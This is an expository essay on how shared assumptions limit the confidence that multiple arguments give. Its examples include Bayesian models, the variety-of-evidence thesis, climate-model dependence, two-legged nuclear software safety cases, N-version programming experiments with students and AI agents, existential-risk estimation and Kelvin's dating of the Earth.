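Suppose several arguments point to a high risk of some catastrophe, and all depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, each argument points to high risk with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.2 when it is low. If the assumption is false, that probability is 0.8 in both cases. The arguments are independent conditional on both the level of risk and whether the assumption is true.

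When the risk is high, one argument points to high risk with probability 0.8. When the risk is low, it does so with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.8 / 0.38, or about 2.1. For n arguments that all point to high risk, it is:

Bayes factor = 0.8ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ) = 1 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25ⁿ)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the Bayes factor approaches 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. The table compares these results with those obtained by overlooking the shared assumption and multiplying 2.1 by itself. The last two columns use a prior probability of 10% that the risk is high.

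| Arguments | Bayes factor | Naive multiplication | Chance that risk is high | Chance by naive multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26% | 51% |
| Limit | 3.3 | none | 27% | approaches 100% |

The agreement among the three arguments also raises the chance that the assumption is false from 30% to about 79%. This is because the risk was probably low to begin with, and when the risk is low, three arguments rarely all point to high risk unless the assumption is false.

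A fourth argument that relies on the same assumption would hardly change the estimate. But if somebody showed that the assumption was true, the first three arguments would each have a Bayes factor of 4 and a combined factor of 64, which would raise the chance of high risk from 10% to 88%. Investigating the assumption would therefore be much more useful than looking for more arguments that share it. Safety engineers have a similar problem when they support a claim with two arguments, or "legs", that depend on the same assumption.

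The exact cap depends on how often a false assumption makes the arguments point to high risk, which in the example is exactly as often as a real danger does. A more questionable feature of the example is that each argument still points up or down independently of the others when the assumption is false. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treated unreliable sources this way in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find it strange that sources should share their unreliability but not its direction, and they model a shared fault as a bias that pushes every report the same way.

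Suppose instead that a false assumption has an 80% chance of making all the arguments point to high risk and a 20% chance of making them all point to low risk, with everything else as before. The Bayes factors for one, two and three arguments become 2.1, 2.6 and 2.4, so the third argument now weakens the case for high risk. With ten arguments, the factor is only 1.3. Even when the risk is high and the assumption is true, each argument has a 20% chance of pointing the wrong way, so all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. A long run of agreement therefore suggests that the assumption is false and has biased the arguments.

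### When variety weakens the evidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the common belief that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Some philosophers once claimed to have proved it. Bovens and Hartmann then found exceptions in their own model, partly because of how it treats unreliable sources. In the model, an unreliable source answers at random, so it will sometimes contradict itself. Two matching reports from one source are therefore a reason to trust it, and this can outweigh the benefit of consulting a second source.

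Claveau and Grenier remove that odd feature and still find exceptions. They distinguish two kinds of variety: reports can come from sources whose reliability is independent, or they can concern different testable consequences of the hypothesis. Two sources with fully independent reliability always give stronger support than two that share it completely, but variety in the consequences tested doesn't always strengthen support, even in the extreme cases.

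One of their numerical examples can be retold as a story about a dam. Before anyone inspects the dam, there is a 50% chance that it is weak. A third of weak dams have cracks at the east end, but only 1% of sound ones do, and the same figures apply separately to the west end. There is a 75% chance that the inspector is reliable. If he isn't, there is a 33% chance that he reports cracks everywhere and a 67% chance that he reports none. He reports cracks at the east end, which raises the chance that the dam is weak to 79%.

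If he examines the east end again and repeats his report, the chance that the dam is weak stays at 79%, because in this model the second report can't differ from the first. If he instead examines the west end and reports cracks there too, the chance drops to 67%. Even a weak dam has only about a one in nine chance of cracks at both ends, so the second report greatly raises the chance that he is biased and sees cracks everywhere. That chance was 8% at the start, 39% after his first report and 67% after the second. The more varied evidence therefore supports the hypothesis less than the repeated report does, and the west-end report counts against the hypothesis even though it seems to support it.

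Using two inspectors with independent reliability solves only part of the problem. In another example, the first inspector's report raises the chance of weakness from 50% to 66%. A second inspector's report raises it to 85% if he finds cracks at the same end, but only to 79% if he finds them at the other end, so the more varied pair of reports still gives less support.

In an earlier model, Claveau had found exceptions to the thesis only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so a defender of the thesis could dismiss the exceptions as cases of bad evidence. The inspectors in these examples are much more reliable. Claveau and Grenier also consider partial independence. They calculate that a small increase in the variety of consequences fails to strengthen the evidence in about 28% of the combinations of values their model allows. A small increase in the independence of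 the sources fails to strengthen it in about 2% to 12% of combinations, depending on how independent the consequences are.

These percentages don't measure how often the thesis fails in practice, because nobody knows how often the different combinations occur. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis remains a reasonable rule of thumb. For a risk assessor, the most useful warning is probably the example of the first inspector. If one research group with a known tendency to see danger reports it in a new place, where even a real threat would seldom be apparent, the report may reflect the group's tendency more than a real threat.

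### Atoms, climate models and the speed of light

The most famous example of independent evidence comes from the physicist Jean Perrin. In 1913 he defended the existence of atoms by pointing out that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number gave roughly the same answer. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen, and its modern value is about 6.02 × 10²³. Perrin's methods drew on phenomena as different as the motion of grains in water, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Stegenga and Menon quote, thought the agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

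The thirteen arguments share a premise, because each assumes that there are molecules to count. This is only a small problem, since if there were no molecules, the calculations would produce thirteen meaningless numbers with no obvious reason to match. Perrin's evidence is much stronger than the agreement in the worked example because his methods gave quantities, not just verdicts of high or low. Two verdicts often agree by luck, which seldom happens with measurements that could have differed by factors of ten or a hundred.

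Still, some of the methods were less independent than others. Perrin's four estimates of Avogadro's number from Brownian motion were all too high, at between about 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³, and their errors may well have had a common source. This hardly affects the case for atoms, since the other methods gave numbers of similar size, but anyone who treated the four as independent measurements of the exact value would have been too confident in it. Stegenga and Menon caution more generally that conditional independence guarantees only that a second result adds some support, which may fall far short of what is needed to show that something exists.

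Climate scientists often rely on agreement too. Schupbach cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals, which found 118 articles since 1990 whose authors took confidence from agreement between models. But many of the models are related, because research centres build new models from old ones and borrow whole components, such as the code for the atmosphere or the ocean, from one another. In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti drew a family tree of climate models by comparing the temperatures and rainfall they simulated, and models from the same centre or with a common component tended to be close together. In the same year, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. They compared the models' errors, so the resemblance can't be due to the models all being right.

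Rewriting the code from scratch would give the models separate origins but might leave their assumptions much the same. The grid cells in current climate models are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across, far too coarse to show individual clouds, so every model has to represent clouds with simplified formulas. Two teams that share no code can still make the same mistake about clouds. Some estimates of future warming avoid part of this problem by using evidence from past climates.

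In *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, Winsberg (2021) says that an explanatory account like Schupbach's is the best way to understand variety of evidence in climate science. In a 2018 book, Winsberg considered a climate model that implies an equilibrium sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of more than 2°C. The way the model represents clouds may have produced this result. If a model with a different cloud scheme gives the same result, that explanation looks much less likely.

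Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this doesn't work when the two schemes are incompatible. If the difference between them matters, at most one of the models can be right for a good reason, so their agreement can't be explained by both being right for good reasons. If the difference doesn't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so its agreement rules nothing out. A scientist who doesn't know whether the difference matters still faces one of these two problems, but doesn't know which.

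Harris accepts that agreement is sometimes informative. Suppose exactly one of the people in a room saw a murder, we don't know which one, and they have not colluded. Each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the real witness, whoever that is, would name him too. This seems right, and it means that incompatible climate models can support a shared result even if Schupbach's account can't explain how. But the argument requires that nobody colluded, and models with a common ancestor come close to violating that condition.

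Independence is also a problem for other accounts of agreement between models. Harris (2021) argued in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that models cannot have the probabilistic independence that some defenders of robustness analysis relied on. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this, and also that a result can be false even if many models imply it, but maintains that demonstrating robustness is still worthwhile.

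In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the historical record of measurements of physical constants. They found that the published margins of error were consistently too narrow, much like the overconfident ranges that people give in psychological experiments, even though physicists in different laboratories can repeat these measurements with different equipment.

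In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was wrong by about four times his stated uncertainty. The measurements of the 1930s came from laboratories in more than one country, some using rotating mirrors and others electrical shutters, yet they were generally too low by a similar amount.

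If those measurements had had independent errors, some should have been too high, and their average should have been closer to the truth. One likely explanation is that physicists look harder for mistakes when a value is surprising and stop once it is close to the accepted one, just as some modelers don't recheck a result they wanted. A team can then have its own apparatus, data and staff and still partly repeat the previous team's result. Comparing the published arguments wouldn't reveal this dependence, because it comes from when each team decided to stop checking. Forecasters can become dependent similarly if they see one another's figures before settling on their own.

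## How much confidence a second argument adds

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has a computer-based protection system meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency, and a secondary system that doesn't rely on computers. In a 1991 answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that inspectors would not let the operator run the software without an acceptable safety case. They wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and thorough testing.

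The secondary system helps if the software fails, but it gives no information about how likely that is. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes the two-legged argument the operator offered to address that question. One leg concerned how the programmers had worked, since a careful process tends to produce good software. The other concerned the finished program and drew on testing and static analysis, which means examining code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers the static analysis.

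Engineers had for years used "two-legged" arguments, which support the same claim in two different ways, and a British defence standard suggested pairing a logical proof with statistical testing. But Bloomfield and Littlewood knew of no theory of how much confidence the second argument added, so they proposed a tentative one.

### A limit on the doubt

Suppose the claim is that a reactor's protection system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 times it is needed. Engineers simulate 4,603 such occasions and see no failures. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only about 1% of the time, and Bloomfield and Littlewood take the result to justify 99% confidence in the claim. This assumes that the simulated emergencies are representative of real ones and independent of one another.

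Let a be the doubt that the evidence leaves if the assumptions are true, and let p be the chance that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, which gives:

Doubt ≤ a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 0.01, the doubt can be almost 2%, so a 1% chance of a bad assumption can nearly double it. If both are 0.1, the doubt can be 19%, and the argument guarantees only 81% confidence. More testing would reduce a but not p, so with p at 0.1 no amount of testing could guarantee more than 90% confidence.

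Now add another argument for the same claim, with the same a and p but different assumptions, and let r be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. With probability 1 − r, at least one set is true. If only one set is true, the doubt is at most a, provided that the failed argument does no harm to the sound one. If both are true, the doubt is still at most a, on the premise that two valid arguments are worth at least as much as one. With probability r, neither set is true, and the cautious rule counts the claim as false. Therefore:

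Doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood first derive this formula from a special case in which the two sets of assumptions are never both true. That case doesn't appear to fit their numbers, because if each set has only a 10% chance of being false, there is at least an 80% chance that both are true. The formula also holds without the special case, even if the assumptions aren't independent.

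They also consider pairing the testing argument with a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, the document that states what the program should do. The proof assumes that the specification correctly captures what the engineers need. If it does, the claim is certain, with no statistical doubt left over. If it doesn't, which again has probability p, the claim depends on the testing argument alone:

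Doubt ≤ a(p − r) + r

The table shows the confidence that the two formulas guarantee when a and p are both 0.1. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated the figures for two testing arguments, but only the 98.1% figure for testing plus proof. The rest follow from the formula.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false (r) | Two testing arguments | Testing plus proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 90% |
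| 0.05 | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.005 | 89.55% | 98.55% |
| 0 | 90% | 99% |

When r, the probability that both assumptions fail, is 0.1, they always fail together. A second testing argument then adds nothing to the 81% confidence from the first, and testing adds nothing to the 90% from the proof alone. When r is 0.01, the assumptions fail independently, since each fails with probability 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. When r is below 0.01, they fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

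Even with independent assumptions, two testing arguments guarantee only 89.1% confidence. Multiplying the two doubts of 19% would give 3.6%, or 96.4% confidence. The bound is lower because it does not count the agreement between the two bodies of evidence, so the doubt a remains in full. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which the claim is certain if both sets of assumptions hold, and get 97.2%, which they think is perhaps unrealistically optimistic. The right figure for two testing arguments presumably lies between 89.1% and 97.2%, depending on how much the two sets of tests overlap.

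For testing plus proof, the doubts can be multiplied if the assumptions are independent, which gives 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.019. The proof adds more confidence than another round of similar tests, at least by this cautious calculation, because it removes the statistical doubt that limits the other pair.

The two arguments can still affect each other. If the system fails even once during testing, the proof's claim that the program has no faults must be wrong. The testing argument may survive, because 6,635 successes and one failure still support the 1 in 1,000 claim with 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood also expect r to be higher than independence implies. If engineers discover that their tests didn't resemble real emergencies, they have probably misunderstood the plant, and they may also have misunderstood it when they wrote the specification.

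Another weakness of the formulas is that they use the same p and r whatever the evidence is. Strictly, p should be the chance that the assumptions are false given the evidence, and a surprising test result can change that chance substantially.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, let the evidence change how probable the assumptions are. They model the combination of testing and proof (which they call "verification") as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities directly influence the probabilities of others.

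The network starts with the specification, which is either correct or incorrect. An arrow runs from it to the system's true failure rate, because engineers who work from a wrong specification tend to build a worse system. Another arrow runs from the specification to the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the system responded correctly in each test, because a team that misunderstood the requirements may well have got both wrong. The verification result depends on the specification and the failure rate, and the test result depends on the oracle and the failure rate. The two results together determine whether the regulator accepts the claim.

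An expert has to supply prior probabilities for the specification, the oracle and the failure rate. The model then specifies how likely good results are in each case:

- If the specification is correct, a system with faults has only a small chance of passing verification. If it is incorrect, every system passes.
- If the oracle is correct, a system with failure rate s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. If it is incorrect, the tests never reveal a failure.

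Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each combination of specification, oracle and failure rate occurring along with two good results. To find the doubt, Littlewood and Wright add up the chances of the combinations in which the failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 and divide by the total for all combinations.

In one example, verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, as do 4,602 tests without a failure. Both together leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two-thirds.

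This result is less typical than it looks, because most of the benefit depends on the specification and the oracle seldom being wrong together. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between a correct specification and a correct oracle as 0.075, which would mean that the two tend to be right or wrong together, but the probabilities they print imply a covariance of −0.075. The specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, so if these were independent, both would be wrong 17.5% of the time, whereas the printed figure is 10%. With a covariance of +0.075 and everything else unchanged, their formulas give doubts of about 0.12 for verification, 0.13 for testing and 0.09 for both. In another of their examples, where the dependence is positive, verification leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing 0.074 and the pair 0.062.

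A good test result can make an expert less confident in a system. In one case, the expert starts 99.6% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 times. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

The expert's prior beliefs explain why. If the specification is correct, this expert expects the system to fail about once in 2,500 tests. That rate easily satisfies the claim, but it would produce about seven failures in this many tests. A clean record has less than a 1% chance if the oracle works and is certain if the oracle is wrong, so seeing one raises the chance that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. Since the expert believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, the chance of a wrong specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%, and in that case the expert expects the system to be very unreliable.

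Passing tests can't reduce confidence that a system never fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass them. Confidence can fall when the claim allows for some failures and the evidence shows suspiciously few.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a supportive second argument undermines the first:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
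| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Verification by itself reduces the doubt, but adding it to the tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%. Littlewood and Wright explain that successful testing has already made the expert slightly more suspicious of the specification, raising the chance that it is wrong from 0.034% to 0.042%. Their intermediate figures suggest that verification itself causes most of the increase, because it raises this chance to 3.7%. The expert thinks that fewer than 1 in 100 systems are perfect, and that an imperfect one would almost never pass a check against a correct specification. Passing is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong. The tests had already ruled out most of the bad systems that verification could have caught, so verification added little reassurance to offset this suspicion.

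Littlewood and Wright warn against reading too much into these cases. Some of the expert's beliefs seem unrealistic to them, especially the near certainty that the specification is correct, and the rule that everything passes against a wrong specification exaggerates the effect. They can't say whether such results reflect rational uncertainty or are an artefact of the model, and they are neutral on whether real experts would ever be in this position. They also failed to find the reverse case, in which successful testing undermines a supportive verification. But the examples do show that the premise that two valid arguments are worth at least as much as one is a substantive assumption, even though it seems obvious.

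### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Because r matters so much, it would be useful to know how often separate pieces of work go wrong together. Software engineers have measured this in N-version programming, where several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a few fairly reliable ones make a very reliable system.

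Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their output with that of a reference program that had been through several million.

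Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the required 2.33.

According to their tables, the average program failed about 700 times in a million. An average pair failed together about 13 times, compared with the 0.4 expected if failures were independent. Adding a second program therefore made a complete failure about 54 times rarer, a large benefit but far short of the nearly 2,000 times expected under independence.

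Working at different universities didn't prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common faults. Even so, programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

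Knight and Leveson studied one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of outside experience, and they say that other applications might turn out differently. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

A recent replication replaced the students with AI coding agents. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had agents from five vendors write 69 programs to the same specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. The blog compares the number of tests on which two or more programs failed with the number that independence predicts:

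| Programs | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have had lower error rates than the students', but their failures coincided far more often than expected from their individual error rates. Making programs more reliable is evidently different from making them fail separately. The similar totals in all three languages also suggest that changing the language did little to diversify the mistakes. However, every program came from the same specification, and The Shape of Code reports no known published study of how much a common specification contributes.

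### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose programs would get it wrong. If somebody picks two programmers at random and then an input at random, the chance that both programs fail is the average of θ², which is:

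P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

If two programs chosen at random failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors had no contact.

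Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that 10% of programs fail on a hard input and that none fail on an easy one. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000. This is because when one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

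Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies, so they tried several possibilities. In one, the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. The majority vote then needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. They also point out that if more than half of all programmers would get some input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to get it wrong.

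The formula assumes that everyone comes from the same population and chooses their own methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods, and showed that this can make simultaneous failures less likely. Their paper introduced the idea of forced diversity, which means designing the second version, or the second argument, to avoid the known weaknesses of the first. Each method then has its own θ, and the covariance between the two replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, if one method has trouble only with geometry and the other only with timing, their programs never fail on the same input. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon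 common mode failures*, found that systems more generally can also do better than independence.

Engineers are suspicious of such claims about real systems because they rarely know in advance which inputs will be hard for each method. Bloomfield and Littlewood wonder whether such claims are more plausible for arguments, since people may understand an argument's weak points better than a design's. But they expect that if each argument has to avoid the other's assumptions, it will have less to build on and need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

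### From software to unprecedented catastrophes

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a million tests and a reference program that supplied the right answers. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so an assessor with two arguments about an unprecedented catastrophe has to choose a, p and r by judgement. Bloomfield and Littlewood say that assigning such numbers is hugely difficult even for engineered systems. The tenfold excess of shared failures in the radar experiment can't be used to estimate the excess for arguments about pandemics or particle colliders.

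The limits on confidence don't depend on testing, though. More evidence of the same kind can't overcome doubt about the assumptions behind it, and a second argument helps only as far as r is smaller than p. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation also carries over, except that the assessor has a single question of unknown difficulty, where a programmer has many inputs of varying difficulty. Suppose the question is equally likely to be easy, so that 2% of competent teams get it wrong, or hard, so that 40% do. A single team has a 21% chance of being wrong. Two separate teams have an 8% chance of both being wrong, compared with 4.4% if their errors were independent. People probably know least about how hard a question is when nothing like it has happened before.

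The required confidence also depends on the stakes and on whether there is a backup. These formulas measure doubt about a claim, such as that the risk is below one in a billion, not the chance of catastrophe. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 with no sound argument for the claim, then a second argument that cuts the chance of having no sound argument from 10% to 1% still leaves a total risk of about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed limit. A 98.1% level of confidence may be useful for reactor software with a separate backup system, but it is far too low when there is no backup and everyone could die.

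A long history without a catastrophe may also look like better evidence of safety than it is. It resembles a long run of tests without a failure, but the oracle (the means of recognizing a failure) is defective, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction.

For cases without failure data, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, cites a principle under which there should be a full examination of the scientific and technical issues, a review of precedents in comparable circumstances, an independent assessment where the complexity warrants one, and periodic review as knowledge improves. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such precedents. An independent assessment is still possible, but outside assessors may find the same parts of the question hard, as the students in Virginia and California did.

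A partial substitute for testing would be to give different teams related questions with checkable answers and count how often they get the same ones wrong. This would measure shared failures only on the practice questions, which might be easier than the real one. If the teams all corrected their methods against the same answers, they could also become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

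## Assumptions that depend on context

An engineer who has worked only in a mild climate might write that a clay core keeps water from seeping through a dam. This is true of every dam she has inspected, but it may be false where the ground freezes hard each winter, because ice can crack the clay. She left out the condition "where the ground doesn't freeze" because it held at every dam she knew.

A missing condition is harder to find than a mistake in arithmetic because it isn't in any of the steps a reader would check. Rechecking the premise may not help either. If an engineer concludes from dams in one climate that clay cores work, her colleagues could inspect another hundred dams in that climate and confirm her conclusion every time. She couldn't have listed every condition under which a clay core works, so she listed the ones that varied in her own work. When everyone in a field works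 under the same condition, they never see it vary and have no reason to mention it.

### Five kinds of context assumption

One such assumption is the definition of the catastrophe. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 at 5%, but the chance that one would cause human extinction at only 0.05%. Anyone who uses the 5% in an argument about extinction overstates the participants' estimate a hundredfold. Comparing definitions can also reveal a disagreement. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic in the next hundred years at 0.01%. His definition includes more than extinction, so his figure should be at least as high as the participants' 0.05% if he agreed with them about the risk of extinction,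 but it is a fifth as high.

Assessors also have to decide which past cases are comparable. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories reported that 11 workers had caught infections from dangerous agents, and none of the 11 infected anybody else (Merler et al., 2013, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*). None of those infections involved a virus (Fouchier, 2015, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*), so they are probably a poor guide to how far a flu strain selected for airborne transmission would spread.

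Many estimates assume that institutions and efforts to reduce risk will continue as they are. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, state this assumption and call it "business as usual". They suspect that it overstates future risk because it leaves out new technologies and better governance, but they add that economic development can make global systems more fragile. The assumption can also fail during a catastrophe. For example, a death rate measured while hospitals were functioning would be too low for a pandemic that overwhelmed them.

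A theory that holds at one scale may fail at another. Researchers sometimes estimate the chance of an enormous disaster by fitting a curve to smaller ones. Beard and colleagues describe some who assume a power law for deaths from biological attacks and another who assumes an exponential curve for influenza pandemics. Suppose that one outbreak in ten kills more than a million people. On an exponential curve, only one in ten billion would kill more than ten million. On a power law in which outbreaks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one in a hundred would. A short record of small outbreaks may not show which curve fits better, or whether either holds for the largest outbreaks. Developers extrapolate in a similar way if they predict how an AI system will act in the world from how it acts in tests.

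Finally, a key word may change its meaning partway through an argument. "Gain-of-function" research can mean any work that gives an organism a new ability, or only work that makes a dangerous virus deadlier or more contagious. Someone could truthfully say that most gain-of-function research in the broad sense is harmless, then wrongly conclude that a particular experiment of the second kind is probably harmless too. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, consider the term misleading and prefer "potential pandemic pathogens".

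### How Kelvin dated the Earth and the Sun

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because of a premise that is true over a few hours and false over a billion years. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin supposed that the Earth had begun as molten rock, solidified at a uniform temperature and cooled by conduction ever since. The outside cools first, so a cool skin forms and gradually thickens. As it thickens, the drop in temperature across it is spread over a greater depth, and the temperature rises more gently on the way down a mine. A gentle rise therefore indicates an old Earth:

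t = T² / (πκG²)

Here t is the time since the Earth solidified, T is how much hotter the Earth was then than its surface is now, G is the rate at which temperature rises with depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock.

Kelvin took 7,000°F for the melting temperature of rock and a rise of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, which gave 98 million years. Because the formula squares T, a melting temperature of 10,000°F raised the age to 200 million. The measured rise varied from 1°F in 15 feet to 1°F in 110, and he admitted that scientists knew very little about how heat changes the properties of rock. He therefore set wide limits, of 20 million and 400 million years. (Modern accounts sometimes give the lower limit as 24 million.)

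Kelvin's calculation of the Sun's age assumed that gravity was the source of its heat. In an essay printed just before *On the Sun's Heat* in his collected lectures, he concluded that the Sun had most probably shone on the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

The two results agreed only loosely. The limits for the Earth differed by a factor of twenty, and the result for the Sun was only an upper limit, so it could have been several times higher or lower without contradicting the limits for the Earth. Other arguments seemed to support them. Geikie (1902), a geology textbook, lists a third physical argument, based on how tides slow the Earth's rotation. It also reports that the geological evidence suggested life began probably not much less than 100 million years ago. A reader at the time could have counted four lines of argument for an Earth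 much younger than it is.

Kelvin's arguments all relied on the conservation of energy. *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) identifies three further assumptions in his calculation for the Earth: that the Earth is rigid, that its physical properties are the same throughout, and that there was no undiscovered source of energy. His calculation for the Sun shared only the last of these.

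Kelvin was aware of the shared assumption. He considered whether chemical reactions deep underground might supply the Earth's heat, and called this extremely improbable but not absolutely impossible. In the essay on the Sun, he wrote that people could not expect sunlight for many million more years "unless sources now unknown to us" existed. He attached this condition to his forecast, but it applied equally to how long the Sun had already shone.

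Kelvin also had evidence that the Earth was rigid. He had worked out from the tides that it yields so little to the pull of the Moon and Sun that it must be stiffer than glass and probably stiffer than steel. But that pull reverses within hours, and Kelvin did not specify a timescale when he called the Earth rigid. Rock that resists a force for six hours may flow under a steady force that lasts millions of years.

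His other argument against a fluid interior had a similar gap. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about 20% when it freezes, so a solid crust would be denser than the liquid beneath it and would crack and sink. This is a reason to doubt that the Earth is liquid under a thin crust, but it does not rule out a solid interior that slowly creeps.

### Perry's objection

John Perry thought it hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's calculations, so in 1895 he examined the assumptions. He reminded Kelvin that passages in mines gradually close up and that rocks wrinkle under prolonged force. He conceded that solid rock is not like cobbler's wax, "but 10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great".

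He mentioned wax because Kelvin liked to demonstrate with it. Kelvin would float corks on water, cover them with a layer of shoemaker's wax and place bullets on top. Nothing visible happened at first, but after a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Kelvin used this to explain the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, which had to be stiff enough to transmit rapid vibrations and soft enough for planets to move through. He already believed that the ether was rigid over short periods and fluid over long ones, but he did not think of rock this way.

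If rock can creep, hot material rises and cool material sinks, so Kelvin's formula no longer applies. The moving interior keeps the underside of a thin solid lid hot, and the cool skin stops thickening. The rise in temperature with depth then depends mostly on the thickness of the lid, so it is a poor guide to the Earth's age. Perry couldn't calculate this motion fully, so he treated the interior as a solid that conducts heat very well. He and the physicist Oliver Heaviside found that for the Earth to be billions of years old, its interior would have to carry heat about 100 times as well as the lid. According to England and colleagues, heat moves through the Earth's mantle about 30 to 100 times as fast as it would by conduction alone.

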